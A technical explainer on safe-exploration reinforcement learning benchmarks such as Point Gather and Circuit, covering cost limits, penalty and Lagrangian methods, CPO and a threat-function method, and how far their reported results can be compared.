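# Point Gather, Circuit, Jam and related safe-exploration benchmarks: what they test and how far their results can be compared

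## Background: reward, cost and the limit on cost

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while keeping harmful events rare during the learning itself. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers study it mostly in benchmarks, small simulated worlds that any group can run. In Point Gather (2017), a simulated robot collects apples among bombs. In Circuit (2019), it must complete a lap without hitting a wall, and in Jam (2019), it must leave a room full of moving obstacles. Safety Gym (2019) is a larger collection, and some of its worlds contain "gremlins", moving objects that the robot must not touch. Bombs and walls stand still, so of these benchmarks only Jam and parts of Safety Gym test whether a program can avoid something that moves on its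 own.

### Learning by trial and error

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step it observes the state of its world (for a small robot, perhaps its speed and its distance from nearby objects), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a time limit or a finished task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training means changing that rule.

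The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the reward summed over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

An agent that learns from scratch finds out which actions are bad by taking them. This is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous in the real world. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product on the factory floor, where a bad trial could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt someone working nearby. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world because simulators would fail to capture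 things like human behaviour. Simulation still suffices for many robots. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and moved them to the machines without further training. The practical case for safe exploration therefore rests on tasks that nobody can simulate well enough.

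### A limit instead of a penalty

The usual way to write down the safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost, a signal kept apart from the reward that counts unsafe events, and a number d, the cost limit. The task is then to find the policy that will

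**maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d**

Here r and c with a subscript are the reward and the cost at that time step, and E is the average over many episodes played with the policy. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 at each step where the robot acts unsafely and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, a limit of d = 0.5 then allows an average of one unsafe step every two episodes. A policy is "safe" in this sense only if its average cost stays within the limit, however high its return, so a safe policy may still have accidents.

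An older and simpler approach is the penalty method, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and then trains as usual. The trouble lies in choosing the multiple. Suppose that a robot collects apples worth 1 point each, that the designer will tolerate one bomb per episode on average, and that training could lead to any of three policies:

| Policy | Apples per episode | Bombs per episode | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1.75 | Score at penalty 3 |
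|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 | **6** | **6** |
| Moderate | 8 | 1 | 7 | **6.25** | 5 |
| Reckless | 11 | 3 | **8** | 5.75 | 2 |

The designer wants the moderate policy. With a penalty of 1 per bomb, the reckless policy scores highest, and with a penalty of 3, the careful one does. The moderate policy scores highest only if the penalty is between 1.5 and 2. To calculate that range, the designer would have to know each policy's apple and bomb counts beforehand, but training is how the designer is supposed to learn them. The range also changes with the reward for an apple. If an apple is worth 2 points, the range moves to between 3 and 4, and the earlier penalty of 1.75 now produces the reckless policy. The limit of at most one bomb per episode stays the same because it is measured in bombs.

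The same thing happens in experiments, though less tidily than in this example. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged simulated robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. It incurred very high costs when the multiple was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed multiples between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, with ten independent training runs for each. The right multiple depended on the task and on the cost limit. Even with the results of the whole sweep, the multiple they picked for a limit of 25 on one task led to an average cost of 4.75, which was far more cautious than the limit required.

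For some problems, no multiple works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an argument for constraints throughout deep learning, give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x no higher than ε. The answer is the point where sin x equals ε. Adding c·sin x to the objective as a penalty puts the minimum at π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and at 0 for any c above 1, which meets the constraint by far more than necessary. It is unclear how much this matters for a CMDP, where the theoretical results are more favorable. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that constrained reinforcement learning can in principle be solved exactly with the right multiple, but they add that finding it may be as hard as the learning problem itself.

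A limit on cost can still be hard to meet, but it is easy to state and, as Ramirez and colleagues stress, easy to check. Anyone can compare the measured cost with the stated limit and see whether the limit has been relaxed, whereas a lower penalty can pass for routine tuning.

### The methods that recur

A Lagrangian method is a penalty method whose multiple changes during training until the policy meets the cost limit. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's cost, subtracts the limit, and adds a small fraction of the difference to the multiple, which is kept at or above zero. If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 35 and the fraction is 0.1, the multiple rises by 1. Once the cost drops below 25, the multiple shrinks and the reward counts for more relative to the cost.

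Under this rule, the multiple accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is too high and starts to fall only after the cost has come down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the cost therefore tends to overshoot the limit and swing around it. They damped these swings in their tests by making the multiple also respond to the size of the present violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues tested on Point Gather, instead calculates a new multiple at every update and is designed to satisfy the limit each time.

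Two other methods in the benchmarks need no cost limit. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the return the agent can expect after taking each of a finite set of actions. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. In the original Atari experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed at 10%. Random actions do no harm in a video game, but a random action next to a wall may well cause a crash.

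Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the world to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over the next few steps. It picks the best sequence, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this scheme the receding horizon. MPC works well only if its predictions are accurate, and a stationary obstacle is much easier to predict than one that wanders.

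### What the limit applies to

Different papers may use the term "cost limit" for limits on different quantities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. Three kinds of limit recur in the benchmarks discussed here.

The most common limit is on the expected cost per episode, as in the formula above. Achiam and colleagues discount the cost, while Ray and colleagues add it up without discounting. If γ is 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted total, so the same d permits more late collisions with discounting than without.

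The limit can be set on the average cost per step, which is the total cost divided by the length of the episode. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) uses both this limit and a discounted one. When all episodes are equally long and costs are not discounted, the average and the total differ only by a constant factor. When lengths vary, an agent can look safer by taking more steps. One collision gives an average of 0.1 in a 10-step episode and 0.01 in a 100-step episode.

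The last kind is a limit on the probability of any accident during an episode. The matching measurement is the crash rate, the share of episodes with at least one collision. Take two robots that each play 100 episodes. One touches a single bomb in each of 20 episodes, and the other touches ten bombs in each of 2 episodes. Both have an average cost of 0.2 per episode, yet their crash rates are 20% and 2%. The two quantities do have a fixed relation in one direction, which Wachi and colleagues give as an inequality:

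**P(at least one accident) ≤ E[number of accidents]**

An undiscounted cost limit of 0.1 therefore guarantees a crash probability of at most 10%, if every accident costs at least 1. But a crash probability of 10% does not limit the number of accidents, so Mestres and colleagues treat the two requirements as related but not equivalent. If the episode ends at the first collision, there can never be more than one, and the average number of collisions equals the crash rate. Readers can convert one measure into the other only when the benchmark stops the episode after a crash.

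### Safe at the end, or safe all along

The CMDP formula describes a single policy, which in practice is the policy at the end of training. Safe exploration also concerns every policy the agent uses while learning. Stooke and colleagues write these as two separate problems. The first requires the final policy to respect the limit d, and the second also requires this of every earlier policy.

An algorithm can meet the cost limit at the end of training but exceed it along the way. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, which usually did this. With the four-legged robot, the cost looked acceptable until about the 350th round of training, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply before the Lagrange multiplier could adjust enough. A table of final results would not show this. Mestres and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the common methods, including CPO, still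 generally do not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit throughout learning.

The two aims can conflict. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) evaluates safety during and after training separately. It uses a "shield", a filter that blocks actions it rates as too risky. A very strict shield keeps the agent safe early on, but it can also stop the agent from gathering the experience it needs to learn a good policy, and stop the shield from becoming more accurate.

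To measure safety during learning, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of training steps. They want it to cover everything the agent did during training, including the random exploratory actions that researchers often switch off in separate test episodes. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that, because the cost rate is an average, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start.

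### What a benchmark settles

The designers of a benchmark normally fix the simulated world, the robot, the task, the reward and the events that count as a cost. Researchers who use the benchmark make many of the other choices that affect their results. The Safety Gym environments provide the cost at every step, but Ray and colleagues deliberately let users choose the kind of constraint and the value of d. Unless they follow a common protocol, researchers also choose the length of training, the number of independent runs and the baselines, which are the existing algorithms they compare a new one with.

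Changing d alone can change which method meets the limit. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot presses buttons, Spoor and colleagues compared the plain Lagrangian rule with a version of Stooke and colleagues' rule. At a limit of 10, the plain rule ended with an average cost of 7.8 and the other with 15.6, so only the plain rule met the limit. At a limit of 25, the plain rule ended slightly over, at 26.7, and the other just under, at 24.9. The margins at 25 are small compared with the spread between runs, so the reversal may be partly due to luck. The gap at 10 is wide, and a paper that reported only the limit of 25 would not have shown it.

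## Point Gather: collecting apples among bombs

Point Gather is a shorter and easier version of a task from rllab, a collection of 31 simulated control problems. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) released rllab in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* so that researchers could compare algorithms on the same tasks. In the original task, now known as Gather, a robot (either a three-link swimmer or a four-legged "ant") moves around a bounded area with 8 units of food and 8 bombs. Each unit of food adds 1 to the reward and each bomb subtracts 1, so the best possible score is 8.

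The robot has to learn how to move and where to go at the same time, which was too hard for the eight learning algorithms that Duan and colleagues tested in 2016. None averaged above zero over the course of training with either robot, and all eight averaged 0.0 with the swimmer. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the failure to naive exploration and instead trains the swimmer to move before giving it the Gather task.

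The score is also hard to interpret because hitting a bomb lowers the reward. A robot that never moves scores 0, and so does one that collects four apples and hits four bombs. In effect, this is a penalty method with the penalty weight fixed at 1.

Achiam and colleagues removed both difficulties in 2017. They replaced the robot with a point mass, which needs no gait and can be steered with two numbers, and they counted bombs as a cost separate from the reward.

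| | Gather in rllab (2016) | Point Gather (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Swimmer or ant | Point mass |
| Food units or apples | 8 | 2 |
| Bombs | 8 | 8 |
| Reward for food or an apple | 1 | 10 |
| Effect of a bomb | Reward falls by 1 | Cost rises by 1 |
| Longest episode | 500 steps | 15 steps |
| Highest possible return | 8 | 20 |
| Cost limit | None | 0.1 |

The simulator places the apples and bombs at random at the start of each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route and has to react to what it senses. In rllab's Gather task, the robot senses the distance to nearby objects through readings like those of a laser scanner.

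### What a limit of 0.1 allows

The limit allows the robot to hit about one bomb in every ten episodes. Achiam and colleagues apply it to the discounted cost, but with a discount factor of 0.995 and only 15 steps, this makes little difference. A bomb hit at the last step still counts for 0.995¹⁴, or about 0.93. The equivalent undiscounted limit is therefore between 0.100 and 0.107 bombs per episode, depending on when the robot hits them. The robot can hit a bomb in at most 10.7% of episodes.

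Discounting barely affects the return either. Two apples give 20 points, or 18.6 after discounting if the robot reaches both at the last step. The best achievable average is probably somewhat lower than 20, since a random layout may put an apple too far away or behind several bombs.

The limit applies to an average over both layouts and episodes. A policy may avoid every bomb when the apples lie in the open but drive through one that blocks its way. If it hits a bomb this way in one episode out of ten, it is still safe by the definition of a CMDP.

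Each round of training used 50,000 steps, or about 3,300 episodes, so a policy exactly at the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode still hits about 330 bombs per round. These hits do no harm in a simulator, and the large batch keeps the standard error of the average cost to about 0.005. A measured cost of 0.1 is therefore unlikely to be off by much more than 0.01.

### How CPO takes a step

In each round, CPO has to choose a new policy that earns more reward and stays within the cost limit, without first running it. This is difficult because the new policy may take the robot to places that the current policy rarely visits, and the data contain little about what happens there.

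CPO gets around this with an approximation. It estimates the reward and cost of a new policy as if the robot kept visiting the same states as now and only its choices in those states changed. This is accurate for small changes to the policy and less accurate for large ones, so CPO also limits how far the new policy may be from the current one. The policies within this limit form the trust region. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the robot visits. Achiam and colleagues set the maximum, δ, to 0.01. Their policy picks each action at random from a bell curve whose mean is set by a neural network. If the width of the curve stays the same, a δ of 0.01 lets the mean shift by about 0.14 standard deviations.

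Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the distance with a quadratic one. It then looks for the change x in the network's parameters that will

**maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ**

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, that is, how fast each rises as the parameters change. The number c is the measured cost minus the limit, and the matrix H describes how strongly each change in the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions.

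A policy with only two parameters shows how this works. Suppose that raising the first parameter by a small amount adds 3 times that amount to the return and exactly that amount to the cost. Raising the second adds 4 times the amount to the return and nothing to the cost. Let H be the identity matrix, so that the step can be at most √0.02, or 0.141, long. With a cost limit of 0.1, CPO would propose these steps:

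| Cost now | Change in parameter 1 | Change in parameter 2 | Predicted change in return | Predicted cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | +0.085 | +0.113 | +0.71 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.132 | +0.68 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 0 | +0.141 | +0.57 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.30 | −0.141 | 0 | −0.42 | 0.16 | – |

When the cost is zero, the step that most improves the return also stays within the limit, so CPO takes it. At a cost of 0.05, the same step would exceed the limit, so CPO shifts its update towards the parameter that adds no cost. At 0.10, it does not change the first parameter.

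At a cost of 0.30, no step inside the trust region brings the cost down to the limit. CPO then takes the step that lowers the predicted cost the most, regardless of reward. In the example, this recovery step lowers the predicted cost to 0.16, and an ordinary step can then reach the limit.

The last column shows where CPO differs from a Lagrangian method. The multiplier is the weight given to cost relative to reward. CPO recalculates it from the current batch, so it can go from 0 to 3 in a single round if the measured cost requires it. A Lagrangian method adjusts its existing multiplier a little at a time.

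Finally, because the straight-line predictions may be wrong, CPO checks the proposed step with a backtracking line search. It tests the step against the more accurate estimates that the straight lines replaced, and shortens it until the predicted cost and the distance are acceptable. The search reuses episodes from the current batch, so CPO can measure the new policy's true cost only in the next round, after the robot has followed that policy and hit any bombs.

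### The guarantee on paper

Achiam and colleagues present CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every update nearly satisfies the limit. The word "nearly" matters here. They prove that if CPO solved its trust-region problem exactly, the next policy would satisfy

**cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²**

where ε measures how much the new policy changes the danger in the worst state. To calculate it, let the new policy choose one action and the old policy all later ones, and compare the expected cost with that of following the old policy throughout. The largest difference in any state is ε.

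With the Point Gather settings, the factor multiplying ε is about 5,600. If, in just one spot beside a bomb, the new policy is one percentage point more likely to hit it, ε is roughly 0.01 and the bound allows 56 bombs per episode, although the world contains only eight. The bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0014. It is this loose partly because the discount factor of 0.995 makes the formula treat the task as about 200 steps long, when an episode has 15.

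A stricter version of the update adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, and the margin grows with the distance from the old policy. If the first policy were within the limit and the estimates were exact, this version would keep every later policy within it too. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because, for discount factors near 1, the margin becomes so large that the policy would hardly change. They used the looser update, with further approximations. The bound therefore cannot explain a good result on Point Gather, where the support for CPO comes from the experiment.

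### The 2017 experiment

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with two other algorithms on Point Gather, using five seeds. The first, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits the size of each step as CPO does but ignores the cost. The second, a Lagrangian method they call primal-dual optimization, used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. All the algorithms used the same network size, batch size and discount factor.

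CPO kept the average cost on Point Gather almost exactly at the limit of 0.1. TRPO went over the limit, which shows that a robot trained only to collect apples hits too many bombs. Across the five tasks in the CPO paper, the Lagrangian method often corrected too little or too much during training.

The Lagrangian method started with a multiplier of 0, so bombs initially carried no penalty. On the two tasks with a point robot, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting at 1000, which kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return. Taken at face value, a multiplier of 1000 makes the penalty for one bomb equal to the reward for a hundred apples, so it is unsurprising if the robot hardly moves.

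The paper's settings kept the multiplier near its high starting value, although the reason for starting high is that the multiplier can come down later. After each round, the method adds to the multiplier 0.01 times the difference between the measured cost and the limit. The cost cannot be negative, so on Point Gather the difference is never below −0.1, and the multiplier falls by at most 0.001 per round. After 1,000 rounds it would still be at least 999. The experiment therefore tested, in effect, a fixed penalty of about 1000, and is weak evidence of how a Lagrangian method would perform with a moderate start or a faster update rule.

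The same arithmetic makes the default version slow to recover from an overcorrection. One round with an average of 1.1 bombs per episode raises the multiplier by 0.01, and it takes at least ten rounds without a bomb to undo this. With a cost limit as low as 0.1, the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall, because the cost can be far above the limit but never below zero.

The task also partly explains why CPO tracks the limit so closely. CPO recalculates its multiplier from every batch, so it benefits from precise cost measurements, which are easier to get on Point Gather than on Ant Gather, a version with a four-legged robot. Ant Gather has 500-step episodes and a limit of 0.2. A batch of 100,000 steps contains only about 200 full-length episodes, and the standard error of the average cost is about 0.03, six times as large as on Point Gather.

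On the other four tasks, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO an extra safety margin called cost shaping. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). They added this probability to the cost, which penalized the robot for being close to danger as well as for reaching it. In separate tests with the four-legged robot, cost shaping generally brought the true cost closer to the limit, though CPO came near the limit without it. They left cost shaping out of Point Gather because the episodes are so short, so the cost curves for that task show the actual number of bombs (slightly discounted), whereas the main curves for the other tasks include the added probabilities.

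The evidence consists of learning curves, which the reader has to compare by eye. In a doctoral thesis that revisits the experiment, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) calls the comparison qualitative and recommends a measure such as the cost rate instead. He also labels the cost curves "closer to the limit is better". This makes sense if staying below the limit means missing apples, but a policy that collected just as many apples without hitting any bombs would look worse by that standard.

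Achiam still sees an edge for CPO in these results, but adds that "the story is complicated", since CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym in 2019. The 2017 Point Gather results support the fairly narrow claim that CPO can hold a constraint at its limit in a short, precisely measured task, and that it did so more reliably than a Lagrangian method with a multiplier that adjusted slowly.

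### What stationary bombs can test

Point Gather was the example run in the code that Achiam and colleagues released, and the task stayed in use. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) still includes a Gather task, with CPO among the baselines. Other papers kept the apples and bombs but changed the test. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), for instance, raised the limit to 4.

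In its original form, Point Gather tests whether a robot can collect apples while avoiding stationary bombs that it can sense. There are four bombs for every apple, so the robot must choose its route carefully. It cannot do well by standing still, because that earns no reward.

The agent never has to predict where a bomb will be. A policy that keeps clear of each bomb's current position is good enough, but it could fail badly with obstacles that cross the robot's path. A low cost on Point Gather is no evidence either way about whether an agent can predict where obstacles will move.

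The 15-step episodes also make it easy to learn which choices were bad, because a robot that heads for a bomb hits it within 14 steps or not at all. In a long task, a robot may commit to a dangerous course hundreds of steps before any harm occurs, and the algorithm then has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it.

Touching a bomb in Point Gather adds 1 to the cost, however fast the robot is going, and the robot can carry on to the next apple. Hitting a real physical obstacle may stop or damage the robot, and a fast collision is usually worse than a slow one. Achiam describes even the more varied hazards of Safety Gym as crude representations of those in robotics, useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed but not whether a system is safe to deploy.

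## Circuit: completing a lap without hitting a wall

In Circuit, a simulated robot has to drive one lap of a closed track without touching the walls. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019) built Circuit and Jam to test their own method in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*. Point Gather was likewise built to test CPO, in the paper that introduced it. A task built by a method's designers may happen to suit that method, so it is worth checking what Circuit provides to each algorithm.

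A revised version with two more authors, *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2021), appeared at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. It puts more weight on simulators that can be made to produce rare, dangerous situations, and it presents an approximate form of the method that makes the first stage easier. The settings and scores below are from the 2019 version.

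### The track and the score

The robot is the only moving object on the track, and it measures its distance to the walls with simulated lidar (a laser scanner). At each step it picks one of 15 actions, each combining one of five steering options with one of three changes of speed.

| Setting | Value in Circuit |
|---|---|
| Steering per step | 0.15 or 0.05 radians to either side, or straight on |
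| Change of speed per step | +0.02, 0 or −0.02 |
| Speed range | −0.04 to 0.1 |
| Length of an episode | 200 steps, roughly the time needed for one lap |
| Reward for progress | About 1250 points per lap |
| Reward for standing still | −1 per step |
| Reward for a collision | −200 |

The collision penalty is part of the reward, as in rllab's original Gather task. A robot that finishes a lap in 200 steps earns about 6 points per step, so one collision cancels the reward from roughly 32 steps. Maeda and colleagues report the crash rate separately.

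Circuit differs from Point Gather in two ways that affect the results. The robot trains on the same track in every episode, so it can memorise where the walls are. It also has to allow for its momentum. It needs five steps to stop from top speed, and it travels another 0.2 units in that time if each change of speed takes effect before the robot moves.

### From danger to a list of allowed actions

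The method has two stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the algorithm ignores the reward and learns how dangerous each action is. In the second, planning, it learns to earn reward using only the actions it rated safe enough in the first stage.

The rating is called the threat function. For an action a that the robot takes in state s at step t, it is

**threat(s, a) = E[β^(t+1)·d(t+1) + β^(t+2)·d(t+2) + … + β^T·d(T)]**

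where d(k) is the danger incurred at step k, T is the last step and β is a discount factor. The average is over runs in which the robot takes action a now and then follows a fixed reference policy to the end. When a single accident is already one too many, Maeda and colleagues replace the sum with the probability of at least one collision. Suppose that the robot holds its speed at a certain spot and the reference policy then takes over. If 300 of 10,000 such runs end in the wall, the threat of holding speed there is 0.03.

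A DQN estimates future reward in much the same way, but for a policy that keeps changing as it learns. Because the reference policy is fixed, the algorithm can simulate many runs, record which ones end in a collision, and train a neural network to predict the outcome by ordinary supervised learning.

A more careful reference policy gives the robot more freedom, because it produces lower threats and so more actions pass the test. Ideally the first stage would find the least dangerous policy, but Maeda and colleagues found this too hard to compute for Circuit and Jam, so they used a random driver instead. It goes straight with probability 0.6 and turns left or right with probability 0.2 each. It also speeds up or slows down with probability 0.2 each.

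Maeda and colleagues trained the threat network to predict collisions with a single fixed point on an otherwise empty plane, not on the track. They then treated the wall as a row of such points and added up their threats. This sum may overstate the danger but does not understate it if the individual estimates are right. The same network can therefore be used to rate actions on a track of any shape.

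In the second stage, a DQN learns which of the allowed actions earns the most reward. If no action in a state has a threat below the threshold, the robot ignores reward and takes the action with the lowest threat, and keeps doing so until it reaches a state with an allowed action. The DQN treats everything that happens in between as a consequence of the last action it chose, and does not learn values for the states along the way.

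### How low the threshold has to be

A low threat means an action is safe if the reference policy drives from then on. But the DQN drives instead, and it may choose a riskier action at every later step, so the threshold has to be low enough to account for the combined risk of those choices.

Let x be the highest threat that an allowed action may have. At any one step, the worst the DQN can do is to take an action with threat x where the reference policy would have taken one with threat 0. This adds at most x to the expected danger, discounted by how far ahead the step is. If the reference policy itself starts with a threat of at most x, the total over an episode is at most x·(1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−1)). Setting this equal to the cost limit c gives the threshold in Corollary 2 of the 2019 paper:

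**x = c / (1 + β + β² + … + β^(T−1))**

Maeda and colleagues do not report which c or which threshold they used in the experiments. For a 200-step episode and a limit of 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Discount factor β | Threshold x |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0012 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.0005 |

With the simplest bound, a limit on the probability of a crash corresponds to the last row. An action would be allowed only if the random driver then had at least a 99.95% chance of avoiding a crash for the rest of the episode. On a closed track, a driver who steers at random for 200 steps will almost certainly hit a wall, so hardly any action could pass at the start of an episode.

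The experiments avoid this problem by looking only five steps ahead, so the threat in Circuit is in practice the estimated probability that the random driver crashes in that window. This is a sensible warning signal, but the corollary concerns danger over the whole episode and requires a reference policy that is already safe. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge that their reference policy is "not necessarily safe" and call the resulting set of policies approximately safe. If the method has no crashes on Circuit, that result is the main evidence for its safety, and the proof adds little.

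The more recent *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from a better driver than a random one. It assumes that a cautious but suboptimal policy is available, for example from a simulator or recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically and falls back on the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction indicates that continuing could be unsafe. The paper proves that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy. However, somebody has to supply the cautious policy, which is harder than writing down a random one.

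### Five billion steps before training

To train the threat function, Maeda and colleagues drew 100,000 start states and simulated 10,000 paths of five steps from each. That makes up to five billion steps, as many as in 25 million episodes of Circuit. Each step takes little compute because the simulated world contains only the robot and one obstacle. The schedule for the DQN in the second stage ran over only 3 million iterations. If an iteration is one step, these simulations could have taken more than 1,600 times as many steps.

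Even 10,000 simulated paths from one start state give only a rough estimate of a very small threat. If the true threat is 0.0005, about 5 of those paths end in a collision, and chance will often make it 3 or 7. The network also has a separate output for each of the 15 actions. If the paths were divided evenly among them, each action would get about 670, and in most cases none of these would crash. Combining data from similar states can partly make up for this. Starting more runs close to danger can also help, and Maeda and colleagues emphasised this kind of sampling in 2021.

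The collisions in this phase do not appear in the training curves. Maeda and colleagues plot the average reward and crash rate over ten seeds, but the curves for their own method begin with the second stage. On Circuit, the method had the lowest crash rate throughout and the highest reward almost throughout, but it had already learned from a billion simulated paths what leads to a collision. If only 1% of those paths hit the obstacle, that would be ten million collisions. The ordinary DQN and CPO had no such preparation, so their curves include the crashes from which they learned to avoid walls.

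Leaving out the simulated collisions is reasonable if the first stage runs in a simulator and the second in the real world, because only real collisions can cause damage. The curves then show how safely a robot learns a task after extensive simulated practice at avoiding obstacles, but not whether the method learns more safely than a DQN or CPO when all start untrained. A fair comparison would give the other algorithms the same simulated data or count the collisions from both stages.

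Methods with a separate safety stage often raise this question. *Bresa* (2025), which studies robots that work in contact with objects, uses a baseline that also learns to estimate risk before starting the task. When the estimated risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes control. The baseline first learns its risk estimate from simple movements collected offline and keeps improving it during the task, so a training curve can show at least some of the accidents it learns from.

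For the comparison with CPO on Circuit, Maeda and colleagues ran the code that Achiam and colleagues had published, but they do not report the cost limit they set. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the crashes in the CPO curve exceeded the limit or were within it.

### Results on three tracks

Maeda and colleagues tested the trained policies on the original track and on two tracks not used in training, a narrower track of the same shape and a circular track of the original width. The table gives the return, with the crash rate in brackets. The number after "DQN" is the collision penalty added to the 200-point penalty already in the reward.

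| | Threat function + DQN | 4-step MPC | DQN, 0 | DQN, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original track | 1439 (0%) | 1055 (35%) | 1432 (5%) | 933 (40%) |
| Narrower track | 377 (0%) | 959 (55%) | −151 (100%) | −145 (99%) |
| Circular track | 130 (0%) | 351 (0%) | −189 (100%) | −171 (100%) |
| Computing time per episode | 1.0 s | 36.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

On the original track, the DQN with no extra penalty does almost as well as the new method. Its return is 7 points lower, and its 5% crash rate, at 200 points per crash, would be enough to explain the difference. Apart from the crashes, the two seem to drive equally well, and both cover more than a lap. The gap in crash rates is uncertain because Maeda and colleagues do not give the number of test episodes. If there were 100, a method that never crashed in testing could still have a true crash rate of up to about 3%.

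The result for the DQN with the extra penalty is harder to explain. The crash rate rose from 5% to 40% and the return fell by a third, although doubling the penalty for a collision should make a robot more careful. Most likely the larger penalty disrupted training. Maeda and colleagues call this baseline a DQN with a Lagrange penalty, but on Circuit the multiplier stays fixed, so it is a penalty method and the result is not evidence about Lagrangian methods. They also tried an extra penalty of 20 but left it out of the table of test results.

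The large differences appear on the new tracks, where both DQNs crash practically every time and seem to crash early. If each episode includes one collision, the DQN with no extra penalty earned about 49 points before crashing on the narrower track and 11 on the circular one, which is less than a twentieth of a lap. Maeda and colleagues explain that the DQN has no information about where the new walls are. The threat function does receive their positions, and MPC simulates the new track directly. The test therefore shows that a robot that has memorised one track cannot drive on another, but not how a DQN would do after training on many tracks, as agents in Point Gather train on a new layout every episode.

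The new method never crashes on the new tracks, but it makes little progress. Without collisions, its return is the reward for progress minus a penalty of at most 200 points for standing still. Its average reward for progress on the narrower track is therefore at most 577 points, which is less than half of the lap it is supposed to complete. The same calculation gives at most 330 points on the circular track. One likely reason for the limited progress is that the summed threats of nearby wall points rule out most fast actions on a narrow track. Another is that the second-stage DQN learned to drive only on the original track. The ordinary DQNs' results show that this skill transfers poorly, and the threat function can prevent crashes without making the DQN drive well.

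On the narrower track, MPC earns more but crashes more often, with a return of 959 points and crashes in 55% of episodes. Which method is better depends on how serious a crash is. Assuming one collision per crashed episode, the penalty would have to rise from 200 to about 1,260 points, roughly the value of a whole lap, for their returns to be equal. That penalty may be too high for a toy car, but it is far too low for a car with passengers.

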